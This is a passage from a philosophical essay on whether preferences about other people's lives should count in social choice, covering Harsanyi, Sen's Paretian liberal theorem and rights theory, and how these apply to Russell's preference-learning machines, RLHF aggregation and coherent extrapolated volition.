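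Harsanyi's wider theory might exclude part of the objectors' 150 units on other grounds. He built social utility out of what he called personal preferences, which included concern for family and friends, and kept moral preferences separate. An objector's considered judgment about the rite might be a moral preference, but disgust at it probably wouldn't be.

In a 1988 essay on Hare's work, Harsanyi recognized that if a utilitarian counts malevolent preferences, a large enough ratio of Nazis to Jews would make genocide the policy with the highest total. According to Chang, he now agreed with Dworkin that a utilitarian has reason to leave out every external preference, even an altruistic one. In the household, that would change his total from −125 to 20.

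But the argument from goodwill can't justify excluding the friend's 5 units. His wish is itself an example of goodwill, and satisfying it hurts only the neighbours who hear the noise. Harsanyi needs a different reason to exclude it, such as Dworkin's worry that people with many admirers get extra weight.

### Laundering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences". Chang describes Goodin's proposal to use "input filters", which remove certain preferences before anyone adds up the rest. Goodin thinks the decision procedure itself can provide the reason for a filter. A community that decides by adding up what people want has committed itself to some view of why their wants matter, and not every want fits that view.

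Suppose five friends choose a restaurant by asking each other what they feel like eating, and one names a place only because he knows another can't stand it. The others can ignore his answer without a theory of which food is best, because they asked what he felt like eating and he answered out of spite. But if they had asked which evening he would enjoy most, all things considered, his answer would have been a good one. Kaplow and Shavell want to know what people value all things considered, so they have no reason to filter out such preferences.

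Chang accepts a filter because he thinks a utilitarian's commitment to equal concern requires one. The measure he derives adds up only personal preferences, and on the household figures it lets the woman continue. He insists that a liberal must exclude external preferences completely, because enough of them can outweigh personal preferences however little weight each one gets. If the town counted them at a tenth of their strength, the total would be 0.5 and she would narrowly win, but ten more objectors would defeat her.

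### What the exclusion costs

Excluding all external preferences can also block bargains that everyone wants. If we leave aside the friend and the ill-wishers, each objector could offer the woman half a unit's worth of money to give up the rite. She would receive 75 units for something worth 50 to her, the neighbours would sleep, and each objector would pay 0.5 to avoid a loss of 1, so all 161 people prefer the deal. But a planner who counts only personal preferences values the rite at 20 and the deal at 0, because the woman's 75 units come from the objectors, whose relief doesn't count. Ranking the rite above a deal that everyone prefers violates the Pareto principle.

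Chang thinks a liberal should let the deal go ahead. In his view, everyone is entitled to the outcome that is best on personal preferences alone, but people may trade it away if they all want to. So a planner would first find the outcome that ranks highest on personal preferences. If everyone prefers another outcome, she considers only those that everyone prefers to the first, chooses the best of them on personal preferences, and repeats the process if necessary. In the example, the deal replaces the rite, and the woman can't end up with less than the 50 units she started with. A town that counted every preference could have banned the rite without compensating her.

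Chang allows such trades on the grounds that external preferences are objectionable when other people have to make sacrifices for them. When everybody agrees, nobody is asking anyone else for a sacrifice.

Kaplow and Shavell reply with a thought experiment in which two policies leave everyone equally well off, but one is far fairer. Each person is then given an extra penny under the unfair policy. Everyone now prefers that policy, so Chang has to choose it, however unfair it is. They conclude that on his view fairness has only infinitesimal weight. Their own proof assumes continuity, which here rules out a view on which a tiny gain in welfare outweighs any unfairness, however great.

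Chang accepts that a penny can be decisive. He points out that continuity would also rule out some theories based only on welfare, such as the rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person and uses the welfare of the next worst-off only to break ties. The penny objection is strong if unfairness is bad in itself, whether or not anyone minds it. But on Chang's view there is unfairness to correct only if someone has a complaint, and a woman who gladly accepts 51 units for a rite worth 50 to her has none.

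His procedure also makes the ranking of two outcomes depend on whether a third is possible. Suppose a lawyer's fee makes the deal cost the town 1 unit overall. If the woman has lost her voice and can't perform the rite, paying her to stop is worse than no rite and no payment. But if she can perform it, the deal ranks above the rite, which ranks above no rite and no payment. Kaplow and Shavell think logical consistency requires that a ranking not depend on what else is possible. In this case the dependence is common sense, because nobody should pay her to give up a rite she can't perform.

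Unanimity is a bigger practical problem. The ill-wishers would hate to see the woman paid, and if even one of them prefers the status quo, not everyone wants the deal. Chang considers a looser rule that would allow a trade if everyone who loses by it in personal terms favours it anyway and it raises the total with every preference counted. That would remove the ill-wishers' veto, although their spite would still count in the total. Chang expects policymakers will rarely find a bargain everyone prefers, so his theory would usually give the same answer as counting personal preferences alone.

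### Russell's proposal for machines

The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied Harsanyi's idea to AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell wants machines whose only objective is to realize human preferences. Such a machine would start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them mainly from how people behave (as Rohin Shah explains in his summary of the book).

If everyone had a machine that served only its owner, the least considerate owners would do best, because their machines could use plans that more considerate owners' machines would rule out. In Shah's example, Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, so her machine arranges for him to be even later. The machine of someone who wished others harm could do much worse.

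The alternative is a machine that weighs everybody's preferences, and its designers have to decide what to do about preferences that concern other people. Russell considers two people, Alice and Bob. Each one's utility is his or her own well-being plus the other's well-being multiplied by a coefficient of concern. In the notation used above for double weight,

$$u_A = p_A + a_{AB}\,p_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_B = p_B + a_{BA}\,p_A$$

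Suppose $a_{AB}$ is −2, so that Alice enjoys Bob's misery, and Bob doesn't care about Alice. An act that lowers Bob's well-being by 10 units and leaves Alice's own well-being unchanged raises her utility by 20, so a machine that added up their utilities would do it. Russell follows Harsanyi and proposes that the machine treat a sadistic coefficient as zero. The act then counts as a loss of 10, while Alice's own well-being counts as much as before.

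The sum favours hurting Bob only if Alice is an extreme sadist who cares more about his misery than about her own welfare. But a crowd of people who each dislike him slightly can have the same effect, so the proposal matters even if extreme sadists are rare.

But Russell's rule gives −125 for the household, because the 150 objectors object to what the woman does, not to her well-being. Thomas Cederborg's rule might address their complaint by giving her influence over which preferences about her an AI adopts.

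Envy and pride are harder because they depend on how Alice is doing compared with Bob. If $e_A$ is the combined strength of her envy and pride, then

$$u_A = p_A + a_{AB}\,p_B + e_A(p_A - p_B) = (1+e_A)\,p_A + (a_{AB}-e_A)\,p_B$$

As Russell points out, envy and pride affect the weight Alice gives to Bob's well-being just as malice does. If she is fond of Bob, with a concern of 0.1, but her envy is 0.3, the weight is −0.2. A machine given only that total would classify her as a mild sadist, and setting the weight to zero would discard her affection along with her envy.

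Russell leaves open whether a machine should ignore envy and pride. One reason to ignore them is that otherwise the more envious person gets more. If Alice and Bob envy each other equally, the extra terms cancel when the machine adds up their utilities. But if $e_A$ is 0.5 and Bob isn't envious, Alice's well-being has a weight of 1.5 and Bob's has 0.5, leaving aside their concern for each other.

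But envy differs from sadism because a machine can relieve it without hurting anyone, by making Alice's own life better. How people compare with others can also affect things they plainly have an interest in. A man much poorer than everyone else on his street may lose friends and customers because of it, and a machine that ignored every comparison might overlook those losses.

Shah finds Russell's discussion of cases involving many people more speculative than the rest of the book. He thinks that if everybody has a powerful machine, people may keep penalizing one another for antisocial behaviour much as they do now. He also thinks it will be extremely hard to build a completely accurate model of how behaviour relates to preferences. Russell's rule for sadism needs such a model, because the machine has to tell one motive from another. A neighbour who complains about the chanting may be tired,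 devout or spiteful, and he might use the same words in each case.

### Spite in AI systems

A machine that gives no weight to human spite could still become spiteful itself. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. An agent may be spiteful towards everyone, a particular group, or only those it thinks have done wrong. By this definition the sincere objectors aren't spiteful, because they would be just as content if the woman lost interest in the rite. The ill-wishers would then have to find some other way to make her unhappy.

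Macé and colleagues suggest several ways training might produce spite. If developers select whichever system scores highest in a group, a system can improve its chances by lowering the others' scores. Spite can also work as a threat, since rivals may give way to an agent that will accept heavy losses to hurt them. A system that learns by imitating people may copy their habit of retaliating when it does them no good, or infer that they value retaliation. And a tendency that was useful in training may carry over to situations where it only does damage.

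Developers could respond by rewarding systems for their absolute performance instead of their rank, and by filtering spiteful examples out of the training data. This filter has to come earlier than Russell's, because a designer who sets every sadistic coefficient to zero when adding up human preferences might still train the machine on thousands of examples of people taking revenge.

These proposals are conceptual, and Macé and colleagues don't report any tests on AI systems. They aren't confident that developers could make a system less spiteful if their other efforts to control its goals had failed. They also note that a less spiteful AI could get worse deals from ruthless rivals, though they expect this effect to be small because the rivals may not know about the change.

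They also admit that spite is hard to distinguish from justified punishment. They want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour when punishment deters it, but they classify a desire to harm wrongdoers for its own sake as spite. Kaplow and Shavell would count people's satisfaction at seeing vicious criminals punished as they deserve, while Harsanyi would exclude resentment. A woman who wants her attacker sent to prison may want safety, justice or his misery, and she may not know how much she wants each.

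## Sen's proof that liberty and unanimous preference can conflict

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the Indian economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that leaving people free in their private lives can conflict even with a rule that a government may override private choices only when everyone, including the people making them, would prefer that. Under this rule, nobody could lose to a majority. By contrast, when a town adds up welfare, enough mild objections can outweigh the woman's devotion to her rite.

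### The theorem

Sen considers rules that take everyone's ranking of the possible outcomes and pick out the outcomes society may choose. The rules use only the order in which people rank things, not how strongly they feel. He asks for three conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule must allow at least one outcome whatever rankings people have, however odd or intolerant.
- **The weak Pareto principle.** If everyone strictly prefers one outcome to another, society must not choose the second when the first is available.
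- **Minimal liberty.** At least two people each have a protected domain containing at least one pair of outcomes. Whichever of the two the person prefers, society must not choose the other when the preferred one is available.

In symbols, if $C(S)$ is the set of outcomes that society may choose from the available set $S$, and the pair $x$ and $y$ belongs to person $i$'s protected domain, minimal liberty requires that

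$$x \succ_i y \ \text{ and } \ x \in S \ \Rightarrow\ y \notin C(S)$$

and the same with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. The two outcomes should differ only in something private to that person. Sen's example is the colour of her walls. If she would rather have pink than white, society should let her, even if most people would like to see them white. He requires this for two people because a dictatorship would pass a test that required it for only one.

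Each condition looks modest, but Sen proved that no rule can satisfy all three.

### Prude, Lewd and one copy of a novel

Sen illustrates the theorem with two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either one of them reads it or nobody does.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Second | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
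| Third | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude thinks the book indecent, but he would rather suffer it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more. The proof then takes three steps:

1. If Lewd isn't reading the book, whether Prude reads it is Prude's business. He prefers not to, so society must not choose "Prude reads it".
2. If Prude isn't reading the book, whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's business. He prefers to, so society must not choose "nobody reads it".
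3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle society must not choose "Lewd reads it".

No outcome is left, because society would have to rank $L$ (Lewd reads) above $N$ (nobody reads), $N$ above $P$ (Prude reads), and $P$ above $L$, which is a cycle.

The conflict can also arise when the two protected pairs have no outcome in common. Suppose one person's pair is $x$ and $y$, and another's is $z$ and $w$. From best to worst, the first ranks the four outcomes $w, x, y, z$ and the second ranks them $y, z, w, x$. The first person's liberty rules out $y$, and the second's rules out $w$. Both prefer $y$ to $z$ and $w$ to $x$, so the Pareto principle rules out $z$ and $x$, and no outcome is left. If the two people have the same pair, the conflict arises whenever they disagree about it. A rule with an unrestricted domain must apply to all these rankings, so choosing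 the protected pairs more carefully can't guarantee that the conflict never arises.

### The preferences behind the cycle

An example with invented numbers shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose Prude loses 1 unit of welfare if he reads the book himself and 3 if Lewd reads it. Lewd gains 2 units if he reads it himself and 3 if Prude reads it.

| | Prude | Lewd | Total | Total without external preferences |
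|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prude reads it | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Lewd reads it | −3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

These numbers reproduce the two rankings. If each man cared only about his own reading, Prude would lose 1 unit by reading and Lewd would gain 2, so both would prefer "Lewd reads it" to "Prude reads it". They agree that Prude should be the one to read it only because of what each wants the other to do. Excluding external preferences, as Dworkin proposes, would therefore remove the cycle here.

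Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, object to the example because there is only one copy. Somebody has to decide who gets it, so the case is about how a planner should allocate a scarce good, whereas people normally decide for themselves what to read. But the conflict remains if each man owns a copy. Left alone, Lewd reads his and Prude doesn't, which gives Prude −3 and Lewd 2. If Prude read and Lewd didn't, Prude would get −1 and Lewd 3. Both would prefer that, although each would have to act against his own taste in reading.

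The 151 households that would all prefer a general ban on their rites are in the same position. Kaplow and Shavell side with the Pareto principle in such conflicts, whereas Sen takes them as a reason to doubt that the principle always holds.

Earlier disputes about external preferences were mostly about outvoted minorities. Sen's theorem shows that acting on a preference can also intrude on someone's protected domain when everybody shares that preference, including the person concerned. Prude would rather read the book himself than have Lewd read it. But he has not agreed to read it, and an official who put it in front of him would have to stop him from closing it. This matters for any proposal to act on whatever everyone would prefer, because people can rank two options the same way without consenting to either.

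### Sen's limit on the Pareto principle

Sen himself preferred to limit the Pareto principle. According to *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003), his 1976 solution relies on the idea of a liberal individual, who wants his preferences to count only so far as they are compatible with what others want within their own protected domains.

Suppose Lewd is liberal in this sense. Prude wants to leave the book unread and Lewd wants to read it, so respecting both domains ranks $L$ above $N$ and $N$ above $P$. Lewd's preference for $P$ over $L$ conflicts with that ranking. He would still be amused to see Prude struggle through the novel, but he doesn't want society to act on that preference. Without it, the two men no longer count as unanimous, and society may let Lewd read. One liberal is enough in this example because unanimity requires both men.

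People often separate what they prefer from what they want officials to act on. Some of the townspeople distressed by the rite, for example, still think the choice is the woman's. The solution leaves both men with an outcome that each likes less than another they could have had. It also works only if somebody is liberal, because the conflict returns if Prude and Lewd both insist that their full rankings count. Sen had already written in 1970 that the best guarantee of liberty might lie in "developing individual values that respect each other's personal choices".

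Giving up unrestricted domain by assuming that nobody meddles would also avoid the conflict, but it wouldn't help officials decide what to do when people do meddle.

### Blau's and Gibbard's limits on rights

Others keep the Pareto principle and limit the rights. In 1975 Julian Blau proposed a test for meddlesome rankings that doesn't require measuring how strongly people feel. Prude ranks $N$ first, $P$ second and $L$ third. The step from $N$ to $L$, which concerns Lewd's reading, contains the step from $N$ to $P$, which concerns Prude's own, so Prude minds Lewd's reading more than his own. Lewd's ranking likewise shows that he cares more about Prude's reading than his own. Blau would let society set rights aside when people's rankings are meddlesome in this way.

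That removes the cycle, but it withdraws the protection just when people's interest in each other's lives is strongest. Without either man's right, the Pareto principle excludes only "Lewd reads it", so society could make Prude read the book. Prude would lose control of his own reading because of his opinion about Lewd's, even if he had never tried to stop Lewd from reading.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people can waive their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, calls these rights "alienable". If Prude exercises his right to leave the book unread, Lewd will exercise his own right and read it, which Prude likes less than reading it himself. So Prude does better by waiving his right, and society may then choose "Prude reads it". Lewd doesn't need to waive his right, since this outcome is his first choice.

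If Prude signs such an agreement, a liberal has little reason to object. It resembles the deal in which the objectors pay the woman to give up her rite. But Gibbard's rule is based on people's rankings, so it can treat Prude as having waived a right even if nobody has asked him. He might refuse the agreement because he thinks such rights shouldn't be for sale, or because he doesn't trust Lewd. If Lewd has his own copy, he could agree not to read the book and then read it in private, so someone would have to monitor him.

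*The Distribution of Rights in Society* groups Blau and Gibbard together because both weaken the idea of a right to make it consistent with the Pareto principle. It proposes several weaker rights of its own and acknowledges that these have deficiencies too.

### Rights as limits on what society may choose

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued against Sen that rights limit which outcomes society can choose among, rather than helping determine how society ranks them. People first settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and society then chooses only among the possibilities that remain. If Lewd has read his copy and Prude has left his on the shelf, society has nothing left to decide about their reading.

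Gotoh and colleagues quote a similar criticism that M. J. Farrell made in 1976. If two outcomes differ only in something private to one person, he argued, a liberal would say that there is "no social choice to be made" between them. Farrell admitted that deciding which differences are private would take value judgments and political dispute. It is easy to decide that the colour of a shirt is private, but when a smoker and a non-smoker share a public room, letting the smoker choose already gives him priority over the other person's claim to clean air.

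Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) developed Nozick's idea into an account of rights as permitted moves in a game, and used a counterexample against Sen's definition. As Pattanaik and Xu retell it, two men each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first would rather they matched, and the second would rather they differed. Neither knows what the other wants, so each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad for him. With their rankings, both choose white. Given that the first man wears white, the second would rather have worn blue, so under Sen's definition society has violated his right, even though he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered with him.

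This is a good objection to defining liberty by whether people get the outcomes they prefer. On the game account, each man has a right to choose his shirt if both colours are permitted moves for him and nobody else may make a move that stops him. The men's preferences affect which shirts they choose, but not what rights they have.

Pattanaik and Xu doubt that a list of moves captures every right. An employer may fire a Muslim worker for stealing but not for being a Muslim. The move is the same in both cases, so the list would need to mention the employer's reason. The same difficulty arises if the baker stops serving the woman with the rite, since he may be closing early or punishing her for how she worships.

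The game account doesn't remove Sen's conflict either. When Prude and Lewd each have a copy and make only permitted moves, they still reach an outcome when both would prefer another. Gotoh and colleagues cite several versions of the impossibility that other theorists have proved for rights in games. They also quote Sen's 1992 reply that society must still decide which moves to permit: "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'".

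Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has generalized the theorem to people who understand the same events differently, and that the conflict can still arise. Lewd, for example, may think of Prude's reading as an education, while Prude thinks of it as a penance.

It is less clear how often this conflict would matter in practice. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) describes members of a community writing rights into a constitution that they all accept. If they choose well which actions to protect, such conflicts should be unlikely and reduce welfare only slightly. This is more reassuring about shirts and wall paint, which few neighbours care about, than about worship and sex, where liberals most want protection and other people often mind a great deal.

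### Whether the theorem applies to AI trained on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare an AI model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train the AI model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats the raters as voters and the answers as outcomes. He concludes from Sen's theorem that if this training is democratic, it can't let more than one rater build their private ethical preferences into the AI model regardless of what the others prefer.

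Mishra tries to illustrate this conflict with an example that doesn't produce it. Raters rank three answers about a political party: it is fascist (1), it isn't (2), and the matter is complicated (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra gives priority to A's preference for 3 over 1 and B's preference for 2 over 3, and says that the result conflicts with the Pareto principle. A conflict would require both raters to prefer 1 to 2, but B prefers 2, so society can choose 2 without overriding either of those preferences or any unanimous one. To reproduce the case of Prude and Lewd, B would have to rank the answers 1, 2, 3, although Mishra describes him as strongly opposed to calling the party fascist.

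The mistake is in the example and doesn't affect Sen's theorem. But Mishra also claims that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, which doesn't follow. Sen proved only that some sets of rankings produce a conflict. If a project's raters don't have such rankings, the theorem doesn't rule out a model that respects all their protected choices.

Ordinary training also doesn't try to meet Sen's conditions. Minimal liberty requires that at least two people each have the final say over some pair of outcomes, but standard RLHF gives no rater a final say over anything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that pooling the labels of unrepresentative contractors produces an "implicit aggregation rule". A rater can be outvoted even on an answer about her own religion. It is also unclear why any one rater's private domain should include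 a statement about a political party that the model may repeat to millions of users.

The Pareto principle isn't guaranteed either. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score answers with a linear formula. Even the best such model for the training objective can reward an answer more than one that every voter prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy study whether richer reward models or changes to the comparison data could prevent this. However, their voters are principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity, which have no private choices to protect, so restoring the Pareto principle among them wouldn't by itself create Sen's conflict.

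Whether the condition of unrestricted domain applies depends on what developers promise. If they claim that their method will respect everyone's protected choices and shared preferences whatever people want, Sen's theorem refutes the claim. If they claim only that it works for the people whose preferences they have collected, they need evidence about those preferences, which the labels may not provide. A rater who marks an answer down because she thinks other people shouldn't read it is expressing an external preference, but her label looks the same as one from a rater who found the answer useless to him.

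A reward model also hides the conflict when it does arise, because it gives every answer a number and so its ranking can't contain a cycle. If the raters' preferences resemble Prude's and Lewd's, and developers intended to protect each rater's private choices, the finished model would have to violate one of the conditions, and no one could tell which from the scores alone.

Recent research on RLHF and social choice has focused more on how training weighs different groups than on Sen's conflict. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) observes that RLHF doesn't directly address how to combine conflicting preferences, and cites several papers, some from 2025, on problems such as giving minorities too little weight. It proposes a mathematical method for building other social objectives into AI systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*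 lists further alternatives, including personalized models and MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to do as well as possible for the group the model serves worst. Giving a minority more weight may help its members, but it doesn't give any of them a protected domain.

Personalization comes closer to doing so. Mishra likewise recommends building models for particular groups of users and requiring developers to disclose how they combine raters' votes. If each user can decide how her own assistant answers, a majority of raters no longer decides for her. But, as with giving Prude and Lewd a copy each, people can still object to what others read or hear. A father may set up his assistant to avoid a subject and still mind that his neighbour's assistant discusses it with the neighbour's children.

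## What idealization does to preferences about other people's lives

Sen's theorem and most rules for adding up welfare take people's preferences as they are. But people can change their minds about how others live. A townsman who wants the rite stopped might drop his objection if he learned what happens at it, and a neighbour who has never thought about the rite might object if she considered it. Some philosophers think that what is good for a person depends on what she would want after changes like these. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies a similar idea to what a superintelligent AI should do.

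### Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton

Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in his behaviour, from his true preferences, which he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He later called these true preferences "informed" in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment. B won't work, but medicine A will. Ron's informed preference is therefore for A, although he has never asked for it.

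The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy and summarized as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that might affect what he wants, using only logic, the science of his day and publicly available evidence. Any desire that survives is rational under this test.

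Rosati (1995) thinks the natural next step is to require full information, as Peter Railton did. Metapsychology's review of Railton's essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, quotes his thought experiment, in which an ordinary person, A, gains complete knowledge of himself and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, becoming A+. We then ask what A+ would want A to want. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author explains why it isn't enough to ask what A+ wants for himself. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but his fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look.

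Railton's question is about A's own good, so the answer may not settle what A+ thinks about other people. A townsman's A+ might still believe the rite is wrong, yet want A to stop brooding about it because it ruins A's evenings. To find out whether the objection survives idealization, we have to ask A+ what he would want the woman to do.

### The steps of CEV

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what people would want for the world as well as for themselves. The AI he proposes would predict how everyone's wishes would develop under four changes and act on the resulting wishes where these agreed strongly enough.

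The first change is to suppose that people *knew more*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A isn't helping him. The second is to suppose that they *thought faster*, which also covers thinking better. A person planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might think of a much simpler method given another week.

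The third is that they *were more the people they wished they were*. Most people have traits they would get rid of if they could, and the AI would take that wish into account. The fourth is that they *had grown up farther together*. Nobody forms opinions in isolation, so the AI would also have to predict how people would influence one another as they matured.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result of idealization to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. He uses "spread" for how unpredictable the result is and "muddle" for how far it contradicts itself.

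### Objections that dissolve

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on a website that explains ideas about AI, describes a man who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he wants this out of kindness. If he saw a printout of all his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would change his mind about the ban.

He stops wanting the ban without learning anything new about shoes. He learns that he is bitter, and he thinks bitterness is a bad reason for a law. A man who already knew he was bitter, and felt entitled to be, might still want the ban.

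Some dislikes have even less basis. Harsanyi notes that a person who resents a bad teacher may, years later, dislike a stranger with the same accent and never realize why. If one of the townspeople dislikes the woman for a reason like that, he would presumably stop once he realized why.

In Yudkowsky's main example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Suppose we could look inside Fred's mind and found that this reason is a rationalization, and that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to grow into a being of pure energy who hates nobody. He would eventually learn that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred would only get stronger. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that killing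 Steve is not part of what Fred would want at a medium distance.

Steve may really hurt people, though. If he does, the idealized Fred would no longer want him dead but might still want somebody to stop him. So idealization can remove a person's hostile preference and leave a legitimate complaint about harm that he had been using as an excuse for it.

### Convictions that survive

Suppose a neighbour thinks it degrading for anyone to pour blood over their own head, even if they do it gladly and in private. She knows exactly what the rite involves and has listened to a woman who performs it defend it. She doesn't claim that it hurts anyone, she wishes the woman well, and she is content to be a person who cares about dignity. The four changes need not alter her view.

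The effect of idealization on an objection that God forbids the rite is harder to predict, because people disagree about whether the objection involves a factual error. Yudkowsky doesn't settle this in advance. If some moral argument is so clear that any open-minded person would accept it, he expects the AI to discover that when it extrapolates people's views. He imagines Islamist programmers agreeing to his procedure because they expect everyone to end up accepting Islam. Believers and atheists could both support the procedure, each expecting it to prove them right, though it can't do so for both.

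Harsanyi also thought that informed people would still disagree. He argued that correct information is the same for everyone, so any remaining differences must come from innate drives, experiences and social influences. That includes differences over how others should live. Harsanyi recognized that even sadism and malice may be among a person's true preferences, so he excluded them separately. Under Yudkowsky's third change, a sadist who is ashamed of his cruelty might lose it, but one who is comfortable with it might not.

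### Objections that appear or grow

Idealization can also produce objections that nobody has yet. Yudkowsky points out that slavery once seemed normal and harmless to many people, and he wants the AI to find out which of today's common practices would come to seem like crimes against humanity. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and not knowing the basic laws of physics.

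These would be different kinds of objection. A caged chimpanzee is a possible victim, so people who came to object to the cage would be saying that it harms somebody. But an adult who doesn't know any physics usually doesn't harm anyone else. Horror at his ignorance would be an external preference about how he lives, even if the people who felt it were wise.

Yudkowsky also imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. He asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" If programmers previewed what their AI would do, they might be as shocked as the abolitionists, and their shock might be just as poor a guide.

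People in 1800 had an actual external preference against interracial marriages. Much of it rested on false beliefs about race, so idealization would probably have weakened it. Idealization would probably also have made many people who accepted slavery object to it. How people feel about a practice now is therefore a poor guide to what they would think of it after idealization.

But the change in American opinion since 1800 isn't a case of idealization, because opinions also change through fashion, fear and force. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* warns that not every change is an improvement. We couldn't find out what is right just by predicting what people will think in a thousand years, since by then they might all have accidentally altered their brains to be blissfully happy. The example supports idealization only to the extent that people came to accept interracial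 marriage because they learned more and thought harder about it.

### Actual distress and idealized objections

The distress a person feels now is easily confused with an objection she would have only after idealization. Consider three neighbours who know about the rite. The first lies awake because she believes the woman kills stolen cats for their blood, but the woman buys blood from the butcher. The second is the one who thinks the rite is degrading, and she lies awake too. The third never thinks about the rite, but she would decide it was deeply wrong if she knew more and reflected for years.

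| | Distress now | Objection after idealization | Effect of the rite on her now |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour | Yes | No | Lost sleep |
| Second neighbour | Yes | Yes | Lost sleep |
| Third neighbour | No | Yes | None |

The first two neighbours feel bare-knowledge distress, which is a spillover in the literal sense, though not necessarily a harm or a reason to stop the rite. The rite has no effect on the third neighbour. Her idealized self is hypothetical and can't be distressed by it, so an AI that restricted the rite to spare her would not be preventing any spillover.

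A client whose bookkeeper steals from him is harmed even if he feels nothing, because he has lost his own money. This doesn't show that the third neighbour is harmed, since she has lost nothing. Harsanyi discusses a similar case, in which a man dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. He still wouldn't enjoy caviar today. Similarly, the third neighbour would mind the rite if her conscience changed, but that doesn't show that the rite harms her today.

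The comparison isn't perfect, because people value caviar for its taste, whereas a moral objection is about what happens in the world. Harsanyi insists that people want more than pleasant experiences, so the rite arguably frustrates the third neighbour's informed preference even though she feels nothing. He would still leave that preference out of social utility, because it is about what someone else does and he excludes all external preferences.

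She might also come to hold the objection in real life. Yudkowsky wants the AI to act early on such predictions: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." If she will lie awake over it in ten years, her future distress deserves whatever weight the second neighbour's distress deserves today. But this reasoning doesn't cover the many idealized selves that nobody will ever become.

Sometimes an idealized objection is correct because the practice has a victim. An idealized slaveholder would condemn slavery for what it did to the people he enslaved. The harm to them would have been just as great if he had never changed his mind. His idealized objection would be good evidence that slavery harmed someone, but it wouldn't mean that slavery also harmed him.

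### Whether distress that rests on a mistake has a claim

The first neighbour would stop worrying if she knew about the butcher. One might argue that her distress therefore has no claim on anyone. If the town banned the rite for her sake, it would be acting on a wish she would disown once she learned the truth. Yudkowsky similarly says that people may not want anything done in their name that they will predictably regret.

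The obvious reply is that pain caused by a false belief is still real. A mother who hears a false report that her son has died grieves as much as if it were true.

Harsanyi takes a position between these two. When a person's pleasures and displeasures depend on wrong information, he would let her own informed preferences decide how much they count, and he presumes that they would count for less. That seems right for the first neighbour. Once she knew the truth, she would probably say that her weeks of exhaustion had mattered, but that the woman shouldn't have had to give up her worship because of them.

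As with the townsman's insomnia, the pain is a reason to help her, usually by telling her the truth. The mother needs a phone call from her son. If the first neighbour refuses to believe the butcher, her A+ would have to advise her as she is, stubbornness included, and might suggest that she see a doctor or stop listening to gossip. Harsanyi also thinks we may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, although we may not use force to stop him drinking. Likewise, a town that declines to ban the rite for the first neighbour is refusing to help her get something she wants only because she is mistaken, but it isn't forcing her to change her mind.

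The argument from reflection helps less with the second neighbour, whose distress would survive it. But that shows only that her distress doesn't rest on a mistake. It doesn't give her authority over the woman's worship, any more than it gives a thoughtful bigot authority over his neighbours.

### Whether idealization has a single result

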